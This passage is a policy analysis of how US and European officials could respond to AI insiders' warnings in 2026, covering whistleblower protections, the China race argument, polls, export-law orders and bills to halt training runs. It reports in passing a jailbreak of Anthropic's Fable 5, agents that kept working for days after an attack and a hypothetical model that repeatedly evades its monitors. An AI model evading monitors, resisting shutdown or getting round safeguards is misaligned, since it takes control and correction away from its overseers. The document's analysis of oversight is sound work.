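| What protects the person | Confidentiality and a ban on retaliation | NASA removes names, and the FAA waives most penalties for accidental violations | A ban on retaliation, and anonymity for those who use a lawyer |
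| What the public sees | Numbers received and substantiated | Reports without identifying details | Awards and enforcement cases |

NASA's system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly escaped a crash after making the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over in 1976 as a neutral party.

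The system finds hazards well but cannot force anyone to fix them. In November 2018, between the two 737 MAX crashes, at least two pilots reported that the aircraft's nose had dropped after they engaged the autopilot. These reports attracted wide attention only after the second crash, and the fault they described may not be the one that caused the accidents. NASA can disguise the source of a report because thousands of flights take off every day, but only about five companies train frontier models, so even a brief description of a test could reveal the reporter's company and perhaps their team.

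The SEC attracts tips by paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalty when it exceeds $1 million. These awards totalled more than $255 million in 2024. The SEC received about 11,000 tips that year, excluding more than 14,000 sent by two individuals. Similar rewards would be harder to arrange for AI, because preventing a loss of control does not produce a penalty that could fund them.

The NRC is the most useful precedent for frontier companies. Its inspectors can check an employee's claim at the plant. It can also respond when staff are afraid to speak, without first deciding whether a particular dismissal was unlawful. In 2016 it found that operators at the Tennessee Valley Authority's Watts Bar plant were reluctant to raise concerns. It wrote to the utility about this "chilled work environment", and the utility had to explain how it would fix the problem. No US agency could send OpenAI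 such a letter about the fear Korbak describes.

### Quiet reports, public warnings and a deadline between them

An employee who reports confidentially can give a regulator details that a public warning has to leave out, such as logs, which safeguards were switched on and how the model is designed. These details then don't have to be handed to competitors or foreign intelligence services, and the regulator can ask follow-up questions. The main danger is that the regulator does nothing and nobody finds out. The public still does not know, for example, whether the SEC investigated the 2024 complaint about OpenAI's contracts.

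Public warnings are harder to ignore, as OpenAI's retreat in 2024 and the questions about Astra suggest. But an employee who fears a lawsuit will tend to leave out the evidence that could prove the claim. Without it, the warning is only an opinion, which people often judge by whether they like the person who holds it. The warning may then make both sides more certain of their views without telling officials anything new.

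An employee can go to both the government and the press. Frances Haugen sent complaints to the SEC and documents to The Wall Street Journal, so officials had the material in a form they could use while the articles put pressure on them. An employee could also announce that a report exists without revealing its contents, much as Apollo Research may disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm a finding.

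Under the EU directive, a company has seven days to acknowledge a report and up to three months after that to say what it has done. The employee may also go directly to a regulator, which has three months, or six in justified cases. If neither takes appropriate action in time, the employee may go public and keep the directive's protection. This gives the first recipient a reason to act, because the complaint may become public. SB 53 has no such provision, so an employee in California who reports to the attorney general, hears nothing and then goes to a newspaper loses the Act's protection.

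Those deadlines are long for AI, because an employee who complained to the company and then to the regulator could wait six months before going public, while pre-training takes weeks or months. The directive allows an employee to skip the wait if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. But an employee who relied on this exception to warn about a training run could lose their job if a court later decided the danger was not imminent, and AI experts disagree about how imminent the danger is.

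## How do the race with China and party politics change the response?

Officials who find a warning credible may still decide not to act on it. Rivalry with China can make a halt look riskier, because a mistaken halt would give a competitor time to catch up. Suspicion about the speaker's motives weakens the warning as evidence. Party politics helps decide which politicians take up a warning and whether they have the votes to act, but it doesn't change the risk of a halt or the strength of the evidence.

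The first two effects can each be large enough to reverse a decision. In the earlier example with invented numbers, an official's estimate of the chance that a training run warranted a halt rose from 10% to 31% after two independent warnings, above the 25% needed to justify halting it. If fear of China led the official to consider a mistaken halt twice as harmful, the threshold would rise to 40% and the run would go ahead. The run would also go ahead if the threshold stayed at 25% but doubts about motive cut each warning's likelihood ratio from 2 to 1.5, because the estimate would then reach only 20%.

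### The race argument and the insiders' replies

Some opponents of slowing AI argue that a pause would bind only American companies, so Chinese developers would carry on and the United States would lose the economic and military benefits of leading. Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN on 13 September 2026 that Congress should "not smother American innovation", Solender reported.

President Trump made the argument more forcefully in a post the next day. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and wrote that China's president, Xi Jinping, had just announced that his country would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI". He predicted that AI and data centres would do more for the economy than oil, gold, diamonds or the internet. On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

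His account of China was too simple, because Chinese companies have had to pass government reviews since 2023 before offering chatbots to the public. But those rules mainly cover a product's output to users, and they would not stop a Chinese company from training a more powerful model while American companies paused.

Former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner told the New York City Council in October that misaligned AI could eventually be a greater threat than China's AI ambitions, and that the United States could be "racing to build" its own adversary, according to dpa-AFX (2026). If he is right, a country that wins the race by neglecting safety may be worse off than one that comes second. The argument will persuade only officials who already think a loss of control is fairly likely, and that likelihood is disputed.

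Jacob Coxon complained about a race between two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. A US law binding all American developers could achieve the slowdown he asked for without China's consent, but only until Chinese developers caught up. A longer slowdown would need an agreement between governments. After Coxon resigned, Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that no "one company (or country) in isolation" could solve the problem, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams.

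The two governments took a small step towards coordination that month. After Trump met Xi, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. Beijing called the talks the China-US AI dialogue. Talks are a level 1 response, and Trump made his remark about brakes the next day. The channel could still weaken the race argument if each side learned something about the other's accidents, but a joint pause would also require a way to check that both sides had stopped.

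### Do the warnings serve the people who give them?

In 2026, critics again accused AI insiders of marketing, arguing that frightening claims make a product look powerful. The companies do advertise their models' power. On 3 September OpenAI released Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

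That explanation is less convincing for the employees who left. Jonathan Richard Schwarz, who had spent seven years at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had turned down offers from other AI companies because he was worried about how much power they were accumulating. Fear is also a poor way to win over the public. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that in June, before Coxon resigned, 56% of likely voters were more concerned than excited about AI and 18% were more excited. The institute favours oversight, but a 38-point gap is large.

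Another charge is that leading companies want regulation because it would protect them from competitors. Trump raised a version of this suspicion in his post, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them if the government strongly implemented them. But calling for such rules is better evidence that the executives are sincere than that they want protection, unless the rules they want are much weaker than the ones he had in mind.

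In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had shown members of Congress a draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to go to a federal judge to block a model, and no other agency could suspend one. The draft would apparently have made it harder to issue an order like the one in June, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models for nearly three weeks. It would also have overridden some state laws.

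But the June framework on which Anthropic based the draft would regulate only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to the law firm Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic would therefore bear costs that smaller rivals would escape, which would make it easier for new companies to compete. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "more than other frontier labs have done", though weaker than a competing House bill.

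Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft left out some things the company wanted and that it would rewrite the section on state laws. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a company that circulates a bill is showing Congress what it will settle for. The draft is good evidence that Anthropic bargains in its own interest, but it offers little evidence about whether Coxon, who had already left, was right.

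### Republicans in September and Democrats in November

In September the response to the insiders' warnings did not split mainly along party lines. International Business Times Australia reported that Republican Senator Ted Cruz had called AI a "catastrophic risk" on a television talk show and was working on his own legislation. Josh Hawley, another Republican, was pressing for a vote on his bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and the House had two bipartisan bills on frontier models. On 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, Bernie Sanders had announced his plan to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI, so Coxon cannot have prompted it. The main opponents of new rules were Trump and Johnson, who controlled what could become law.

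The White House had also opposed Republicans in the states. In February it wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Voters may have had other reasons to choose him, but the bill evidently did not stop him from winning.

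By contrast, the senators quoted in Mills (2026), *Democrats sound alarm on AI, call for action after Axios reporting*, were three Democrats and Sanders, an independent who votes with them. Democrats had just won the midterm elections and had more reason to make promises. Some were also thinking about the next presidential race. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, a possible candidate in 2028, had set out a plan for regulating AI and said voters hated the technology because they feared losing control.

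This is weak evidence that Republicans had lost interest, because Mills collected one day of reactions in the week of Thanksgiving and her article was about Democrats. That month Republican Nathaniel Moran helped launch the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.

The insiders' message had changed too. In September Hawley could point to a security problem, agents that had hacked other organisations. The November report raised the question of whether companies should build such models at all. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), based on a survey of 129 state legislators and case studies of debates in three states, identifies competing definitions of a problem and disagreement over policy tools among the factors that can make a new issue partisan. The AI Policy Institute's poll fits this account, with more support among Republicans than Democrats for testing models for national security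 (65% to 56%) and for cybersecurity requirements (71% to 65%). An insider with evidence of a security breach is probably more likely to win Republican support than one who asks for a pause.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 in November, and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, the law firm Crowell & Moring reported in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined AI with data centres, and many voters were probably thinking about electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state ballot measures restricting data centres.

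At least one winner, the Michigan Democrat William Lawrence, had used the insiders' warnings in his campaign. He said in September that they showed AI companies were "gambling with our lives", Coxon's phrase, and called for a pause on AI development and data centres. He had already won his primary by opposing local data centres, so the warnings gave him another argument for a position he held.

The new members also include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and now wants federal safety standards and whistleblower protection. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants to ban superintelligence and stop AI systems from designing more capable ones. Representative Ro Khanna of California plans a bill that would similarly limit self-improving systems.

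These plans will be hard to pass. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to advance, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and, if every member voted, 290 representatives, including about 30 Republicans. Democrats can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without any Republican votes, which makes levels 1 and 2 much more likely than level 4 or above.

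### Whose bill is the FRONTIER Act?

The FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on frontier models, shows how bipartisan support can break down. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was among its first cosponsors. Obernolte's office published statements from both and said the bill would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) instead paired him with Scott Franklin, a fellow Republican. Obernolte is still formally the sponsor, but Trahan has since rewritten the bill.

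The dispute is mostly about state laws. The July version would have barred states from adding their own requirements for transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a version that would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her version would also add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Politico reported that Trahan may go ahead without him.

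Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Trahan can introduce her own version in January, when her party will control the committees. But Republicans would have less reason to support a bill without Obernolte, and it would still need at least four of their votes in the Senate. Both versions would leave some protection for the public, so the insiders' warnings do not show which is better.

### What voters say they want

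Most polls found that Democrats and Republicans broadly agreed about limits on AI, although the answers depended on the question.

| Poll in 2026 | Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 1,007 likely voters, June | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it (agree) | 84% | 83% |
| The same poll | Mandatory safety standards rather than no regulation | 82% | 77% |
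| The same poll | Coordinate with allies on standards (support) | 55% | 49% |
| Data for Progress, more than 1,300 likely voters, September | Pause advanced AI for now and permanently ban superintelligence (support) | 72% | 63% |

The first question probably overstates support, because people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements. Forced choices are more informative. In the same poll, a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe beat no regulation by 63% to 17% but lost to mandatory standards by 66% to 21%. In the Data for Progress poll, 68% of voters supported a pause and ban together, but the poll didn't offer a milder option. A senator who wants a halt and one who wants standards can therefore both claim public support, though the forced choice between a ban and standards gives the second senator a better case.

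Voters' confidence in AI seems to follow party politics. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures had reversed, to 44% and 56%, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Trump's return to office and his enthusiasm for AI are a plausible cause. Yet 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans still wanted strict regulation, so this shift had not divided them much on policy.

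The race with China also seems to worry voters less than it worries their leaders. Pew Research Center (2026) found that in June 12% of adults thought the United States was ahead of China in AI, while 36% thought China was ahead. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to put China ahead (43% to 30%). Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that most voters, when made to choose in April, preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, although Republicans were more opposed to regulation.

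### What experiments can add

A poll cannot show whether mentioning a party leader or a rival country changes voters' minds unless it puts the same proposal to randomly chosen groups and includes the mention for only some of them. When ARI, a group that advocates AI safeguards, told 750 Republican voters in May that Trump was considering government tests of advanced AI before release, 47% supported the plan strongly and 30% somewhat (ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026)). Together that is more than the 65% of Republicans who backed national-security testing in the AI Policy Institute's poll, but the two polls differed in wording and sample, so Trump's name may not explain the gap.

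In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, showed voters quotations about AI without the speakers' names. Voters agreed most with Pope Leo XIV, then Hawley, and least with the investor Marc Andreessen, a leading opponent of AI regulation. This suggests that the case for restraint appeals to voters when it carries no party label, but the test did not measure how much a label would change their answers.

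Evidence on rivalry with China is older and less direct. GovAI's 2019 survey experiment, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, tested ways of describing an AI arms race to Americans and concluded that warning people of its dangers requires explaining the trade-offs between policies. Other experiments have found that reminders of a threat from China do not make Americans less hostile to the opposing party. Neither finding shows how the race argument would affect support for a halt to frontier training.

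### Are there insider warnings from Chinese laboratories?

No employee of a Chinese frontier laboratory is widely known outside China to have resigned in protest or published internal safety records, so there is no Chinese government response to compare with Washington's. The nearest example is Chen Deli, a senior researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who told a government-backed conference in November 2025 that AI could take over most human work within 10 to 20 years. He said technology companies should warn the public about the risks, but he did not accuse his employer of anything.

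Staff may raise concerns privately with their company or the government, and foreign journalists would struggle to find out. Public opinion is unlikely to be the obstacle. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries and found that agreement that AI requires regulation was strongest in China, Britain and the United States.

American officials hear about model escapes and failed safeguards almost entirely from American companies. If Chinese laboratories have had similar incidents and kept them quiet, continuing development during an American pause would be riskier for China than the race argument implies.

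## Could a government that believed a warning stop a training run?

Aviation and nuclear regulators can stop a dangerous activity before any dispute about it is settled. No US agency has a comparable power over the training of an AI model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models within a day, but it used an export law. That law would not cover a company training a model in an American data centre with American staff, because nothing is exported.

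### What the FAA and the NRC can do

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX under a federal statute, 49 U.S.C. § 46105(c), that lets the head of the agency issue orders immediately and without notice when an emergency threatens air safety. An airline or manufacturer can ask an appeals court to review the order, but must obey it in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closed five reactors in 1979 under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which lets it issue orders to protect health and to suspend or revoke a plant's licence. Its rules allow an order to take effect at once when public safety requires it, and the operator gets a hearing later.

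Both agencies can act quickly largely because nobody may fly an airliner or run a reactor without their permission. AI developers need no permission to start a training run, so officials have no license to suspend.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5, a general-use version of its Mythos model, on 9 June 2026, with safeguards against its use for hacking. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, found a way around the safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Amazon told Anthropic first, according to Fortune (2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

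According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also contacted senior officials, and on 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. they gave it 90 minutes to do so, without saying what the threat was. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access. President Trump had approved the restriction, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers use Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026).

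The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times 2026, reprinting Bloomberg). This covered foreign citizens living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available, and the letter did not forbid it to train new ones.

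The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government had overreacted. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it.

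Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Officials had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release, so they already knew something about them. But the order came only a day after Jassy's call, which left little time to evaluate the jailbreak itself.

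None of these accounts mentions a warning from an Anthropic employee. Amazon's researchers worked for a business partner and were testing a product that Anthropic was already selling, so they did not need inside knowledge. Their finding was also easy to check, because any official with an account could have tried the same prompts.

The restriction was a very fast level 5 response, and it lasted 18 days. On 26 June the department let about 100 vetted US companies, agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to Lau and colleagues, Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak by then. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also warned that his department "reserves the right to reevaluate".

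The episode also gave officials influence over companies that had received no letter. For about two weeks, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners because the White House asked it to. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate. A president who wanted to pause a training run would probably begin by asking, and after June a company would find it harder to refuse.

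### How far export law stretches

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence. The letter takes effect without public comment, and Kessler said it did not need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the Anthropic letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The firm found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner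 in the world.

The order's weakest point was its claim that using a model remotely counts as exporting it. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, adds that a user sees only the model's answers, never its weights, design or source code. The government's best reply is that a rival can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. But people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software, and the export rules do not treat showing its machine-readable version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The House evidently had doubts too, since in January it passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

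Legion LegalTech, a customer with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the order a week later, apparently before any judge had ruled. Anyone who challenges the next such order will have few arguments, because the 2018 Act exempts most export decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review. A challenger would have to show that the department had exceeded its legal authority or violated the Constitution. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the consultation process that the Act requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)).

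An order about a model's weights would be easier to defend. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export law because they are the technology itself. Giving them to a foreign employee in San Francisco can legally count as an export to that person's home country. Commerce could send a letter about a model in training and bar every researcher who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident from its weights. That might slow the run severely, since frontier companies employ many foreigners. But the remaining staff could continue, and Rozenshtein points out that such a control could exclude the people best able to fix the problem.

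### Other federal powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put defence orders ahead of other work, and allocate materials and facilities for national defence. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the act's information-gathering section to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president could restore the reporting requirement without Congress while the act remains in force, and officials would then at least know which runs were under way.

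Stopping a run under the same act would be harder. The president could displace a training run by claiming the company's chips for government work. But an order to leave the chips idle would use a law meant to direct production to prevent it, and the company would challenge in court whether the order served any defence need.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. A Chinese attempt to steal a model's weights could qualify, but an American model that evades its American developer would be very hard to describe as a foreign threat. The act also forbids controls on "informational materials", and Legion had already argued that Fable falls under that exception. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the act does not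 authorise tariffs, so the government could not count on courts to read it broadly.

Consumer-protection law is a better fit if the insider's records show that the company lied. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which would include telling customers that a model is under control when internal tests show otherwise. In 2021 it made a photo app, Everalbum, delete facial recognition algorithms built on users' pictures, but through a settlement that followed an investigation. To stop a training run quickly, the agency would have to ask a federal judge for an injunction, and it would struggle to show that a model still in training was likely to injure consumers. It would also be unlikely to defy the White House, because the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president can dismiss its commissioners at will.

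A president could also issue an order with no statute behind it. Harry Truman did this on 8 April 1952, when he seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. A district judge ruled against him after three weeks, and the Supreme Court did the same on 2 June. An AI company would probably win a similar case, perhaps faster. But even an unlawful order could delay a training run for weeks if the company obeyed it while suing.

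### Europe reaches the market first

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test a model, with or without outside experts. It can then ask the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the EU market. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

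The listed measures do not include a halt to training, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main pre-training run and expect developers to manage systemic risks from then on. The Commission could therefore ask a company that intends to sell in Europe how it is controlling a run in progress. If the Commission tried to stop the run, the company would cite the exemption in court.

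The Commission's strongest threat is to bar the finished model from a market of about 450 million people. A company that planned to keep the model for its own research could largely ignore that threat.

### The three state laws

California's SB 53 lets the state attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation when a large developer fails to publish required safety documents, report an incident or follow its own safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 with Anthropic's support, according to Lau and colleagues.

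These are level 3 and level 4 responses, and none of the three appears to let an official halt a training run. A state attorney general could ask a judge for an injunction under older law, for example by arguing that the run was a public nuisance. The state would have to prove a danger that experts dispute, and the judge would have no AI statute to apply.

### The bills before Congress

Of the main federal proposals, only the one from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would plainly stop training.

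| Proposal | What it would do | Would it halt a training run? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Make developers keep the means to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems | It supplies the switch, but is aimed at systems already running | Introduced 23 July; not passed |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Make developers take part in a federal testing programme before release | No | Introduced 2025; not passed |
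| Sanders-Casar proposal | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Yes | Sanders announced it in September; not passed |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Require safety plans, incident reports and independent reviews | No | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Secure AI Development Act (Warner) | Create a framework for testing before release, and voluntary incident reports | No | Introduced 21 July; not passed |

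The kill switch bill is a response to the Hugging Face attack, in which agents kept working for days. Its sponsor argued in August that a person who had done the same would have committed a felony (Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026)). An opinion piece in CyberScoop says the bill would let the federal cybersecurity agency order companies to install these switches, but argues that the problem would not be so simple to fix. For instance, a switch on the company's servers would not stop a copy of the model running elsewhere. Training is easier to stop because a developer can already end a run whenever it likes, but no official has the legal authority to order it to do so.

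The FRONTIER Act had the clearest route to a vote. Obernolte said on 17 September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the House could combine it with 11 related bills for a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The disagreement with Trahan over state laws has since made that unlikely, and all five proposals will have to start again in January. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for "catastrophic" AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Lau and colleagues also describe a plan from a business group, the Leadership Now Project, that would let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Deployment again means release, so a company could go on training.

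### A report arrives on Monday

Suppose an engineer at a Californian company sends a file to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre on a Monday morning. It contains logs of an unreleased model repeatedly evading its monitors, and messages showing that two attempts to fix the model had failed. Two weeks earlier, the company began pre-training a successor with the same methods, and the run has ten weeks left. The times below are rough estimates, based where possible on the events of 2026.

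| Step | Who does it | If the company cooperates | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the source and read the logs | The testing centre | 1 to 3 days | 1 to 3 days |
| Repeat the test | The centre, using the company's model | 1 to 3 weeks | Months, if a court orders access at all |
| Order a halt | The White House can ask; no agency has clear authority | Hours to days | Weeks in court, with a poor chance of success |
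| Check that the run has stopped | Inspectors, whom the government would have to find | About a week to arrange | No reliable method |

The centre could read the logs that week. It would want to rule out that researchers had provoked the behaviour deliberately, and the engineer could help with that if the centre could keep in touch without exposing them. Repeating the test would take longer. In June officials could try the jailbreak on a product that was on sale, but this model exists only inside the company, and the centre has no legal right to demand it. METR and Redwood Research needed three weeks for their pilot at OpenAI, even with the company's permission.

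If the company gave the centre access, officials could have a result between the second Monday and the fourth. The White House could then ask for a pause, with about seven to nine weeks of the run left. After watching government testers reproduce the failure, the company might well agree, particularly if it expected a Commerce letter if it refused.

A company that refused to stop would probably finish the run. The Commerce Department could lock out foreign staff within a day, but that would not stop the work. The Justice Department or the FTC could ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order. A judge can grant one without hearing from the company, usually for 14 days with one extension, but only if the government can name a law that the company is probably breaking. On these facts the strongest claim is deception, but a judge might respond to it by ordering the company to correct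 its public statements and letting the training continue.

Sending the same file to the AI Office in Brussels would not be faster. The office could question the engineer anonymously, demand documents and evaluate the model, but these steps would probably take months and would end with a decision about the European market.

Verifying that a training run had stopped would be difficult even if the company cooperated. A power meter or satellite image can show that a data centre is busy, but not that it is training a model, because the same chips also serve customers and run experiments. The company could also save its progress, stop, and resume within minutes, or continue the run in pieces at another site. An inspector would have to read the software records showing which jobs each group of chips is running at every site, including rented ones. Cloud providers such as Amazon could confirm some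 of this independently. The METR staff inside Anthropic could too, though they do not work for the government.

Officials would also have to decide what conditions would end the halt. In June the White House at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. It later accepted a fix to one jailbreak and a promise to work on standards. Engineers have a specific problem to fix when the jailbreak is known. But if the halt were over a model that hides its behaviour, even a clean test result might not show that the repair had worked.

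## What would happen to whistleblowing if frontier AI became a secret state project?

The head of a government AI project could order a training run stopped, which no US official can do at a private company. Staff on the project would also work under secrecy laws, so talking to a reporter, which can get an AI employee fired or sued today, could be a crime. No such project is publicly known to exist, so the best evidence about how one would handle warnings comes from the project that built the atomic bomb and from US intelligence agencies.

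### Forecasts and proposals

The best-known forecast of a state AI project came from Leopold Aschenbrenner in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. In *IV. The Project*, part of an essay series called *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He did not think this required literal nationalisation. The companies might merge more or less voluntarily, or work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave". His main reasons for expecting a government project were that private companies could not keep Chinese spies from stealing model weights and that no chief executive should command such a powerful weapon. He left open how the checks and balances would work.

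That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to be first to AGI. According to MeriTalk, this was the top recommendation of 32. A freelance journalist called the evidence for it "threadbare" in the Obsolete Newsletter. The commission can only advise Congress, which has not set up the programme.

Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, urges the American left to expropriate AI companies, which he sees as embedding themselves in the security state. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes such proposals, arguing that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control in the name of safety or security. A state-owned laboratory could in principle publish its safety tests, so whether a project is secret matters more for whistleblowers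 than who owns it.

### What the government has actually done

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That November President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses the national laboratories' computers and data to speed up scientific research. The White House compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's, but the mission's purpose is not to build AGI. AI developers have committed $2.4 billion worth of computing to the mission, according to the Townhall opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026).

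Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. It is a committee of officials and will not work as a research laboratory (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*, 2026). Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the FTC, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office. It has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to recommend what role the government should play. The force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Clayton has since said that it is considering requiring AI developers to report incidents (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026).

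The government is a customer, a tester and sometimes an enforcer, but it isn't building frontier models. Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true, though the voluntary accord of September 2026 left the companies in charge of their own work.

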